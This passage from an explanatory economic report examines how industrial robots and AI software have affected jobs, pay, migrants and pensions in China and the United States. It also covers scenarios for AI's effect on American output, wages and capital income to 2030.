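Office AI and robotics may not stay separate either. Alexander reports that OpenAI has merged its robotics team into its main research group as its general-purpose models begin to control robots directly, and that it plans to demonstrate its own humanoid robot in 2027. If the same model that drafts contracts can learn to load a dishwasher, progress in software will carry over to physical work faster than it has in the past. Manufacturers will still have to build the robots, though, and will face the costs and production limits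 that make the Barclays forecast so hard to reach.

Money may move from office work to care work more easily than people or machines do. If AI makes offices more productive, governments could tax some of the gain and spend the revenue on care. An American state could raise its Medicaid rates for nursing homes, which could then offer wages that a former office worker might accept.

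## What has automation done to workers in China?

Between 2010 and 2016, workers in the Chinese cities most exposed to industrial robots lost jobs and hourly pay compared with workers elsewhere. Yet many firms that bought robots hired more people. The evidence on AI software is newer and comes mostly from job advertisements.

### Jobs and pay in cities with more robots

*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) followed 7,098 people who were aged 16 to 59 in 2010 and had wage jobs outside farming. It used the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that interviews the same households every two years, so it could compare each worker with the same person in earlier years.

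They estimated how exposed each city was to robots from its mix of industries:

city's robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the city's jobs × robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

Suppose 20% of a city's workers make electronics and 10% make cars, and China has 10 robots per thousand workers in electronics and 30 in cars. The city's exposure is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 robots per thousand workers. The researchers took job shares and worker numbers from the 2000 census, which predates the spread of robots, so that later changes in a city's employment could not affect its exposure.

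Chinese industries may also have bought robots for reasons that affected jobs directly, such as a fall in sales. To isolate the effect of the robots, the researchers predicted each city's exposure from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries. If better robots become available for making cars, for example, car makers in both Europe and China will buy them, whatever is happening in a particular Chinese city.

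The published results are somewhat smaller than those in the 2022 version, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Outcome | 2022 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in the labour force | about −1% | about −1% |
| Employment | −7.5% | −6.7% |
| Hourly pay | −8.9% | −7.8% |
| Monthly hours of people still working | +14% | +8% |
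| Annual pay of people still working | no clear change | no clear change |

In the published version, the chance of having a job falls by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81%. Most of the people affected keep looking for work, and the fall in labour force participation is small enough to be due to chance. People who keep their jobs work about 18 more hours a month, which roughly makes up for their lower hourly pay.

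The pay figures are less certain than the employment figures. They cover only 3,874 people and stop in 2014, because a technical problem left much of the 2016 pay data missing. The margin of error for the fall in hourly pay runs from about 1% to about 14%.

A standard deviation here is a typical difference in exposure between cities and years. The article's main text does not convert it into a number of robots, so we can't tell how many jobs each robot eliminated. The method also compares cities, so it leaves out any benefit that all cities shared, such as cheaper goods. Applying the result to the whole country would be a mistake. Chinese firms installed 96,500 robots in 2016 (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025, *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*), and factories installed 354,000 in 2025. If employment had kept falling nationally at the estimated rate as robots spread, urban unemployment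 would probably be far above today's 5.1%.

Using robot adoption in Europe to predict robot adoption in China is open to question, because robots in a German factory can affect Chinese workers directly if the factory then buys fewer Chinese goods. Lin Xin and Li Chunding (2023) find that foreign robots raise Chinese factory employment through trade in parts and materials and lower it through trade in finished goods. Electronics, a major export industry, also has the most influence on the household study's estimates, and China's export growth collapsed in the same years. But the results barely change when Giuntella and colleagues account for each city's trade and foreign investment, and they are similar when electronics is excluded. Trade may therefore affect the size of the estimates, but it probably doesn't account for them entirely.

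### Who lost most, and how families coped

The least educated workers lost the most. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut employment by about 9% among people with a middle-school education or less and by 3.5% among those who had finished high school. It had no clear effect on people with at least three years of college. Men lost more than women in both jobs and hourly pay.

Employment fell by about 9% among people aged 45 to 59, compared with about 5% in younger groups. Some of the older workers left the labour force, and early retirement rose by 0.4 percentage points from an average of 1%. This works against China's attempt to keep people working longer. Raising the retirement age delays the pensions of older workers who have already been replaced, but does little else for them.

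Younger workers were more likely to retrain. Participation in technical or work-related training rose by 4.2 percentage points among people aged 16 to 24, more than doubling from an average of 3.4%, but did not rise among those over 45. This is understandable, since older workers have fewer years to benefit from a new skill, but it means that offering more courses may not help the people who lose the most.

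Families borrowed to maintain their standard of living. The 2022 version, which includes household results that the published article leaves out, finds no clear change in spending or savings, but the share of households with debts other than a mortgage rose by 1.9 percentage points, from about 20%. They borrowed from banks, friends and relatives. Borrowing helps a family through a short spell without a job, but it makes a permanent loss of income worse.

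Parents also tried to prepare their children for a harder labour market. The share of children in tutoring or other after-school classes rose by 4.3 percentage points from about 18%, mostly because more took academic classes. Total spending on education did not clearly rise, so families may have cut other school costs or chosen cheap classes. The number of children per worker fell by about 1%, far too little to explain China's steep decline in births.

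### Why firms with robots can hire more people

*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses records of Chinese firms' robot imports from 2001 to 2012. Firms that adopted robots increased their employment, average wages, productivity and market share. An earlier version, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, estimates that one robot does the work of about 15 people, well above the five to ten assumed in the earlier discussion of ageing. The firms still hired more workers because they produced and sold much more.

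A firm that buys robots can add workers while total employment falls, as a hypothetical example shows. Firms A and B each have 100 workers and make 100 units. Firm A buys robots, so it needs only 0.8 workers per unit. It cuts its price and sells 140 units, which takes 112 workers. Firm B loses customers, sells 80 units and keeps 80 workers. Total output rises by 10%, but employment falls from 200 to 192. A study of firm A alone would find that robots created 12 jobs, even though the industry lost eight.

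The outcome depends on how many new customers the lower price attracts. If firm A sold 150 units and firm B still sold 80, total employment would stay at 200. Peng Shuhong (2024) finds a similar pattern for AI among listed Chinese companies. Companies that used AI employed more people, but only where demand responded strongly to price and the technology worked well. Companies in the same industry without AI employed fewer. Peng measured AI use from the text of annual reports, which is a rough measure because companies may exaggerate their use of AI to impress investors.

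How researchers measure robots also affects what they find. Song Xuguang and Zuo Mahuaqing matched listed manufacturers with the number of robots in their industry, whether or not each firm owned any, and found that robots reduced net job growth from 2010 to 2019. An industry-wide measure includes job losses at firms that shrink when a competitor adopts robots. A comparison based on each firm's own robots can miss those losses, or even make the effect of robots on jobs look better because it compares the adopter with a shrinking competitor.

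Firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots, so some of the buyers would have hired more people anyway. Exports were also booming for most of the years Freeman and colleagues studied, which made the extra output easier to sell.

The new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones. In a 2021 survey of employers and employees in Guangdong, a large manufacturing province, firms with robots employed more workers at every skill level, according to *How Does Robot Affect the Skill Structure of Enterprises?* The increase was largest among middle-skilled workers, who often had technical posts. A dismissed assembly worker with a middle-school education could not easily have taken one of those posts.

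Some studies find gains for whole cities too, which is harder to reconcile with the household results. Lin and Li find that China's own robots raised local manufacturing employment. Ma and colleagues find that cities with more robots lost fewer jobs when exports slowed between 2010 and 2016, but the difference was small. At the average export shock, employment differed by only about 0.16 percentage points between a city with many robots and one with few.

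These studies may disagree partly because they count different people. Giuntella and colleagues followed people who already had jobs in 2010, while a city's employment total also includes workers who arrived later. A city can gain jobs overall while many of its original workers lose theirs. Automation would produce this result if newly created tasks went to younger or better-educated newcomers. But the disagreement is too large for this to explain all of it, and differences in how researchers measure robots probably matter too.

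The gains that Ma and colleagues found came from higher sales within China. Such gains may be harder to repeat now because domestic demand is weak and prices are flat.

### Migrant and platform workers

Robots seem to have brought more migrants into factory cities while making work less secure for some of them. In *Are Robots Really Replacing Migrant Workers?*, Qi, Zhang and Xu find that robots raised the employment rate of rural migrants between 2013 and 2018. They suggest that robots helped firms expand and split complicated jobs into simpler ones that migrants could do. But a survey of migrants living in cities can miss those who lost their jobs and went home, which would make the effect look better than it was.

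Wei, Zhang and Du, in *How Robots Reshape Urban Labor Market*, also find that migrants were more likely to get work in cities with more robots. The gains were larger for people in non-routine jobs. Middle-aged, low-skilled men in routine jobs were more likely to lose out, which fits the household study's results on age, sex and education.

Some people find worse work than they had before. In *Robots and Informal Employment*, Chen, Zhao and Zhao (2022) used the same household survey as Giuntella and colleagues and found that robots had no effect on total employment but made people more likely to work informally. Less educated workers moved from formal jobs in large firms to small businesses that they started out of necessity. Men and people with a rural registration, or hukou, were affected more. The two studies differ on how many people lost work altogether, but both suggest that robots pushed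 less educated workers out of good jobs.

Workers who lose a formal job often also lose their insurance. Lin Ling and colleagues find that a one-standard-deviation increase in a province's robot exposure reduced the income of its pension fund for urban employees by about 10%, and the number of people paying in by almost the same proportion. The basic scheme for other residents, which pays far less, lost no income. An older migrant who drops out of the urban scheme may never reach the minimum number of years of contributions, which is due to rise to 20.

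Delivery and ride-hailing apps give displaced workers a quick way to earn money. But platforms usually don't treat drivers and couriers as ordinary employees, so many lack unemployment insurance and have to pay the full cost of a good pension themselves. Robotaxis and driverless vans could later take over some driving and delivery work, so a person could lose two jobs in a row to automation.

Migrant workers who lost their jobs used to be able to fall back on family farms. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, millions of migrants lost factory jobs, and many went back to their villages until exports recovered. Returning to farm work is harder today because many younger migrants have never farmed, some families have rented out their land, and machines do more of the work. Liu Dongsheng and Wang Yongzhong (2025) find that robots make low- and middle-skilled workers more likely to return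 from other provinces, but mainly because robots bring industry and higher incomes to their home areas. These workers are returning to jobs in local industry, and those jobs may also disappear in the next downturn.

The hukou system makes these losses harder to absorb. Yan, Kang and colleagues (2026) find that robots raise the risk of urban unemployment more in places where newcomers struggle to get local registration. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) reports that robots worsened the physical and mental health of manufacturing workers, and that hukou restrictions increased the harm. This result is surprising because robots can remove dangerous tasks. Longer hours and fear of losing a job may explain it.

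### AI software and office hiring

AI appears to have reduced recruitment for some office jobs in China, but few of the data show whether existing workers lost their jobs. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and co-authors (2025) used vacancies on the recruitment site Zhaopin to measure how much of each occupation's work language models could do. According to Gan's summary of their results in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), occupations where the models could do more of the work had a falling share of vacancies, bigger differences in pay, and higher requirements for education and experience.

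An earlier report from the university and Zhaopin put exposure in 2024 at 0.89 for editing and translation and 0.68 for jobs in human resources, administration, finance and law. *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) reports that recruitment in the most affected occupations fell between 2022 and 2024.

Some of this decline probably has nothing to do with AI. Weak spending and the property slump also reduced office hiring in those years. Vacancies could also have fallen because nervous workers stayed in their jobs. Whatever the cause, fewer vacancies hurt people looking for a first job most, and youth unemployment is already high.

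Gan also describes a 2026 study by Yu and co-authors, which found that after the release of ChatGPT, occupations more exposed to AI received more applications but fewer positive replies from employers. A shortage of jobs could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if AI made applications easier to write, because employers with the same number of openings would then have to reject more of them.

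Zhang Dandan, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1.62 million matches between jobs and applicants from January 2021 to July 2025. Among applications that were fairly likely to lead to a job, nearly 60% were for jobs that required less education than the applicant had. About 45% of applicants with a college education were matched with jobs outside their field. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that such mismatches are getting worse overall, but that educational mismatch has eased in jobs highly exposed to AI.

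That improvement may not mean workers are better off. If an employer starts asking for a degree for a clerk's job, a graduate who takes it no longer counts as overqualified, even if the work and pay are the same. Graduates who fail to get the job don't appear among the successful matches. Zhang and co-authors also found that education requirements rose in exposed jobs, which could explain at least part of the improvement.

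Studies of AI before chatbots became common were more encouraging. Yu Linhui and colleagues (2024) found that firms with more AI advertised fewer routine jobs but more managerial and technical ones, and paid higher wages on average. Language models can also do some of that non-routine work, so the pattern may not continue.

Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026) describes a July 2026 report from ShanghaiTech University that covers 65,200 tasks in 1,267 Chinese occupations. The report argues that AI is reorganising tasks and that jobs are not disappearing. Task data cannot settle whether jobs will disappear, because a task's exposure to AI does not show how many workers firms will keep.

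### Cai Fang's case for preparing early

Cai Fang (2026), a labour economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expects AI to destroy jobs before it creates enough new ones. In the introduction to *New Trends in China's Employment*, Cai describes two phases. In the first, AI replaces less skilled work and creates jobs for people with more education or skill. The number of new jobs depends on how fast people can learn, so unemployment and unfilled vacancies can rise together. In the second phase, AI matches or exceeds human abilities and, with the help of robots, tends to replace people in all jobs, regardless of skill.

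Cai thinks the first phase is well under way and sees early signs of the second. The research on robots supports the first claim for less educated workers. Much less Chinese evidence supports the second claim, and the introduction gives no date for the second phase or estimate of how many jobs would be lost.

Cai also thinks that labour shortages will influence the direction of technology less than they used to, because AI eases so many constraints at once. If so, China's ageing will not push AI towards care homes and away from the offices where graduates want to work. The finding that ageing countries buy more robots but not more computers is consistent with this concern.

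Displaced workers already often move into less productive work, the reverse of the usual move from farms to factories. Cai calls this a "reverse Kuznets process", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who studied how workers move between industries as countries get richer. Services such as education and health care could absorb many of these workers, because demand for these services grows with income and machines do relatively little of the work. The services need funding, so Cai proposes subsidising these jobs. Cai also proposes broader welfare and public services that don't depend on hukou.

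China is better prepared to use AI than to deal with its effects on workers. Cai cites an IMF index that ranks the country 14th in the world for digital infrastructure but 37th for human capital and labour-market policies. Education takes years to produce benefits, which is a good reason to start early. Cai wants the state to make preschool and upper secondary school compulsory and to support lifelong training.

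The argument for early action is strongest for pensions and insurance. A government can send emergency payments after people lose their jobs, but it can't give a 55-year-old 20 years of past contributions without changing the rules or using public money. Training is less certain to help, since older workers in the household study did not take up more of it. Income support or subsidised jobs may be the right response for them, while training helps their children.

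### Could China have an Engels' pause?

An Engels' pause is a period when output grows but wages barely rise. The economic historian Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. After 1840, wages began to catch up.

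Cai doesn't use the term in the introduction but warns of the same problem, arguing that the gains from AI will not automatically "trickle down" to workers. Freeman and colleagues are more hopeful because firms with robots passed on some of their gains through higher pay and more jobs. But this evidence comes from successful firms, so it doesn't show whether workers as a whole face a pause.

In a fast-growing economy, average wages are unlikely to pause for as long as they did in Britain. If wages and output are adjusted for the same price changes, the British figures imply that workers' share of output fell by about 23% over 60 years. If Chinese output per worker grew by 4% a year and wages stayed flat, workers' share would fall that far in less than seven years. If wages stayed flat for 60 years at that growth rate, the share would fall by about 90%.

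A pause in wage growth could last much longer for particular groups, because rising pay for engineers and managers can hide flat pay for factory workers. The household study's 7.8% fall in hourly pay is relative to less exposed cities, and Chinese wages were rising fast at the time, so many affected workers may have had smaller raises rather than pay cuts. If wages grew more slowly, the same relative loss would be more likely to mean a pay cut.

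## Who gains and who loses in the United States?

Industrial robots reduced jobs and pay in American factory areas between 1990 and 2007. AI software has not raised unemployment so far, though young people seem to find it harder to get the office jobs where people use it most. If AI adds a lot to output by 2030, most of the gain will probably go to owners of capital, and half of American households own very little.

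### Jobs and pay in areas with more robots

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They combined each zone's mix of 19 industries with how quickly those industries adopted robots in other countries (NBER, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*). Giuntella and colleagues later applied the same method to Chinese cities.

American employers added about one robot per thousand workers over the period. MIT Sloan reports that, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots, this lowered the share of people with jobs in the average zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. Nationally, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The national effect is smaller because robots also make goods cheaper for people in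 other areas, who then have more to spend.

These figures imply a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. If about 60% of adults work, there are roughly 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, and 0.2% of 1,670 is 3.3. Robohub gives the same national figure, while the loss in the robot's own area is about six jobs. American factories now add fewer than 20,000 robots a year after replacements. At the old rate of job loss per robot, those robots would eliminate about 65,000 jobs a year out of roughly 160 million. That loss is very small nationally but can be large for a town with one big car plant.

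The local estimates are more reliable than the national ones, which depend on a model of trade between areas. In the 2017 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a fall of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in employment and 0.25 to 0.5% in wages. They also found that the most exposed zones had not been falling behind before 1990, and that the effect of robots was separate from the effects of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment.

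Not all economists find job losses. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. An industry can keep its total employment while particular towns lose jobs, but the displacement Acemoglu and Restrepo describe should still show up somewhere, so the two findings conflict.

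In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines and software had taken over. Differences in these losses accounted for 50 to 70% of the changes in relative pay between groups from 1980 to 2016. Among workers who had not finished high school, they estimate that automation cut real pay by 8.8% for men and 2.3% for women.

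Their more recent work suggests that firms tend to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a unionised plant and could earn $22 in another job. A machine that does the work for $26 an hour saves the firm $4 and costs the worker $8. The firm has good reason to buy it, even though the firm and the worker together lose $4 an hour. This kind of automation can raise profits and inequality while adding little to output.

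### Who is exposed to robots and to AI

Anthropic finds that workers in jobs exposed to robots are more often male, less educated and lower paid than other Americans. The pattern for AI software is nearly the reverse. Anthropic's labour-market study compared workers who held the most exposed quarter of jobs just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the 30% whose jobs had no measured exposure. The exposed workers were 16 percentage points more likely to be women and earned 47% more on average. About 17% had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

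The study uses a narrower measure than most. A task counts only if people already use Claude for it at work, and it counts half as much if Claude only helps with it. Programmers score highest, at 75%, and data-entry clerks score 67%.

AI threatens data-entry clerks more than surgeons, although both can use it. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Most of the growing employment is in the top two fifths, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Only one worker in seven could change jobs with little or no retraining.

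That forecast covers all automation and several other trends, so we can't use it to isolate AI's effect. It does show why average pay in exposed jobs is a poor guide to who will lose. A well-paid lawyer whose firm needs fewer lawyers has savings and a credential, while a receptionist often has neither.

Women may be more at risk for the same reason. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) finds that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations. The gap came mostly from workers without a bachelor's degree. One likely explanation is that women without degrees hold many of the clerical and customer-service jobs. But employers were cutting clerical jobs long before they had language models, so the gap is weak evidence that AI had an effect.

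### Four studies of AI and American jobs

Researchers have looked for the effects of AI software in payroll records, household surveys, occupational pay and national job counts, and their results are not fully consistent. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from the payroll company ADP. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), written by Edlich and Slok for the investment firm Apollo, examines pay. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which was co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

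| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payroll records | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed jobs | Employment fell 6 to 16% in exposed jobs |
| Anthropic | A monthly government household survey | Most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure | No clear change in unemployment; 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start exposed jobs |
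| Edlich and Slok | Pay and employment in 321 occupations, 2015 to 2025 | Occupations with high and low use of Claude | 6.7% decline in real wage growth; no clear change in employment |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | National job counts | White-collar jobs and their 2005 to 2019 trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend |

Unemployment can stay flat while young people struggle to find work. The household survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer. Others go back to university or take a job in a shop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute most of the fall in young workers' employment to slower hiring, which would not show up as layoffs.

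The affected group is also small. About 13 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If a quarter of them work in the most exposed occupations, a fall of 6 to 16% amounts to roughly 200,000 to 500,000 jobs. That is at most 0.3% of all American jobs, too little to stand out in the national unemployment rate.

Anthropic's study could have missed a rise in unemployment of less than about one percentage point among exposed workers. The 14% drop it found in young people's job-finding rate is barely distinguishable from chance. But it found no such drop for workers over 25, and the drop among young people is consistent with the payroll data, which come from a separate source. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, still found no relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Anthropic sells the software whose effects it is measuring, but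 the household survey is public, so others can check the result.

The pay result is harder to interpret, but it seems to mean that pay in exposed occupations ended up about 6.7% below where it would have been. Edlich and Slok call it a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, which could also mean that growth slowed from, say, 2% a year to 1.87%. But their estimate of the total loss suggests a much bigger effect. It is $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary.

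The estimated losses are larger among low earners, at 10.7% in the bottom quarter of the pay scale and 24.3% for service workers. The second figure is implausibly large for a technology that most firms had barely adopted by 2025. Pay in restaurants, warehouses and other hands-on jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so workers exposed to AI on similar pay could have fallen behind even if AI had no effect.

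They attribute this to firms keeping the productivity gains by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with employment adjusting and pay hardly changing. And if firms had mainly stopped hiring beginners, average pay in exposed occupations should have risen, because beginners earn the least. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is more convincing because it tracks individual workers and compares jobs within the same firm, so a slump that hits the whole firm does not distort the result.

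### Other reasons for the missing jobs

The shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs has the weakest link to AI. It is the difference between the actual number of jobs, 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million projected from the pre-pandemic trend. This comparison does not account for other changes since 2019, including slower growth in the labour force.

The timing also suggests causes other than AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganised any work around it. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) makes the same point about finance, information and business services, which began cutting jobs well before AI could have replaced many people.

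The Burning Glass and RAISE researchers mention two other explanations. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic and may have shrunk afterwards, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. Software firms also had a tax reason to cut back, because from 2022 until Congress reversed the rule in 2025, they had to deduct the cost of developing software in the United States over five years instead of all at once. Some of the work may also have gone to cheaper staff abroad.

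None of these explains well why hiring slowed most for beginners in the jobs that AI does best. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But shrinking firms tend to stop hiring juniors first, and technology firms both shrank the most and use AI the most. So AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat, but it probably accounts for well under half of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

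### Three scenarios for 2030

The effects so far may be a poor guide to the next few years, because AI is improving quickly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how three rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who include managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, make up 62% of employed Americans, and AI directly affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from cooks to electricians, is affected indirectly. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI could do, how much of that work firms give it, how much it raises productivity in that work, and how often it replaces a person instead of helping one. The table compares each scenario in 2030 with an economy without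 AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
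| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

A short calculation gives most of the output figure for the substantial scenario. AI does 12% of workers' tasks, the gain on each is 0.45 in logarithms (57%), and workers receive 60% of income:

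0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6 ≈ 3.2%

In the model, this direct gain in productivity is 3.1%. Nearly all of the remaining five percentage points come from higher returns attracting investment, which expands the stock of machines, buildings and computers by an extra 13.8%.

Wages therefore depend heavily on how much investment responds. If it responds only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the substantial scenario is 1.6% lower than without AI, rather than 2.1% higher. If capital is available without limit at a constant price, the average wage rises by 5.6%. Caselli and Manning disagree with Acemoglu and Restrepo over this same issue, and these figures are estimates of how much it matters for US wages.

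In the extreme scenario, whether office workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, pay in cognitive occupations falls by 42%, but only 2.6% of these workers are unemployed. If wages are very rigid, 24% of them are unemployed, while pay is 2.8% higher than it would be without AI.

The model probably understates the harm to people who lose their jobs. In the model, an office worker who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's wage at once, whereas displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20% of their pay when they find a new job. The model also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so put others out of work. But it may overstate the harm in another way, because it assumes that AI reduces work in cognitive occupations overall, and some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that those occupations would shrink at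 all.

Treating 62% of workers as one group also hides many differences between them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, suggests that call-centre workers might retrain as nurses, a job it describes as less exposed to AI. But the paper counts nurses and teachers as cognitive workers, so its average wage for the group combines the wages of people who might lose their jobs with those of people employers struggle to find.

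The analysis also leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In its extreme scenario, electricians and cooks get a 34% pay premium because their labour has become scarce, which would make many more robots worth buying. A pay rise of a third would immediately cut the cost of a robot relative to a worker by a quarter. If robot prices fell by 3% a year, the same cut would take about nine years.

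The data collected so far can't distinguish between the scenarios, because nearly all of the difference between them arises after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and spreading. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI in August 2026. When they ran the answers through the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario.

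### Income from capital

In the substantial scenario, workers' total income is 1.4% higher than without AI and capital income is 18.9% higher. Owners of capital receive about nine-tenths of the extra output. In the extreme scenario they receive nearly all of it, because workers' total income rises by only 0.5%. Who benefits from AI then depends mostly on who owns shares, houses and pensions.

American wealth is very concentrated, and shares are more concentrated than any other asset most families own. The approximate figures below are from the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth for mid-2025.

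| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds | Share of all net wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | 31% |
| Next 9% | 37% | 36% |
| Next 40% | 12% | 30% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 2.5% |

The stock figures leave out shares inside workplace pension plans, which are more evenly spread. The "next 40%" own close to half of all pension wealth and a similar proportion of housing. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, 58% of families owned some shares, directly or through a retirement account, though many of them owned very little stock.

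Suppose first that the labour share falls from 60% to 56% and output doesn't grow at all. Workers lose 4/60 of their pay, or 6.7%. In the Korinek model, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, so its owners gain 4/350 of their wealth, or 1.1%, each year. A household breaks even if its wealth is about 5.8 times its annual earnings.

A household that earns $80,000 would lose about $5,300 a year in pay and need $467,000 of wealth to make up for it. Few families have that much. The median family had $193,000 in 2022, which would bring in about $2,200 a year, so it would end up $3,100 a year worse off. The median family that rented its home had only about $10,000, which would bring in about $120. These figures overstate the gains, because much of a typical family's wealth is the house it lives in, which doesn't earn income from AI profits.

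Growth changes the picture. Anthropic's guide puts output in the substantial scenario at $36.3 trillion in 2030, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. Capital income is about $2.5 trillion higher. Roughly $0.8 trillion of that pays for replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $1.7 trillion for the owners. If they receive it in proportion to their present wealth, and there are 134 million households, the average gain before tax would be:

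| Households, ranked by wealth | Gain per household, if it follows all wealth | Gain per household, if it follows stock ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $400,000 | $640,000 |
| Next 9% | $51,000 | $53,000 |
| Next 40% | $9,600 | $3,900 |
| Bottom half | $640 | $260 |

About $1 trillion of the $1.7 trillion gain is an ordinary return on some $16 trillion of extra capital rather than a windfall. Somebody has to finance that capital by saving more or by borrowing from abroad, and the calculation assumes that each group finances its share. Families that cannot save more would get less than the table shows, and foreign investors would get some of the money.

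For many poorer households, wages matter more than income from owning assets. A care worker on $40,000 would gain about $2,400 a year from the 5.9% rise in pay outside cognitive occupations, several times what the bottom half would receive as owners. A clerk on $45,000 would lose about $135 a year in pay if they kept their job, but could lose $22,500 if they were out of work for six months. A retired couple with $1 million in shares has no job to lose and would gain around $5,000 a year from a half-percentage-point rise in returns.

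Office workers who lose their jobs and have few savings are therefore the most likely to lose in this scenario. Young graduates are at particular risk because they have had little time to buy shares or a house. If robots later take over physical work as well, the care worker will also need another source of income.

### Lower prices and better services

Automation also benefits people as customers. If office work makes up a quarter of a hospital's costs and AI makes that work 20% cheaper, its total costs fall by 5%. Patients and insurers gain if competition forces the hospital to pass on the saving, but the only hospital in a county can keep it. The wages in Korinek's scenarios are already adjusted for lower prices, so adding customers' savings to them would count the same gain twice.

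Past technology has lowered the price of goods far more than that of services. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the price of televisions, adjusted for quality, has fallen by more than 95% since 2000, while the price of hospital services has more than tripled. AI may make services cheaper too, because much of their cost is office work. Legal advice, tutoring, translation and tax preparation could become far cheaper, which would help people who now go without them.

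Poorer families would gain less from this than their need for advice suggests. The poorest fifth of American households spend about 40% of their budget on housing, compared with about 30% for the richest fifth. AI can speed up designs and permits, but it can't create more land in Boston.

Some services would become more expensive. In the substantial scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations rises by 5.9%. If wages make up 70% of the cost of home care, the price of care rises by about 4% in that scenario and by nearly a quarter in the extreme one. A retired couple with shares could afford the larger increase, but a couple living on Social Security, the public pension programme, might not.

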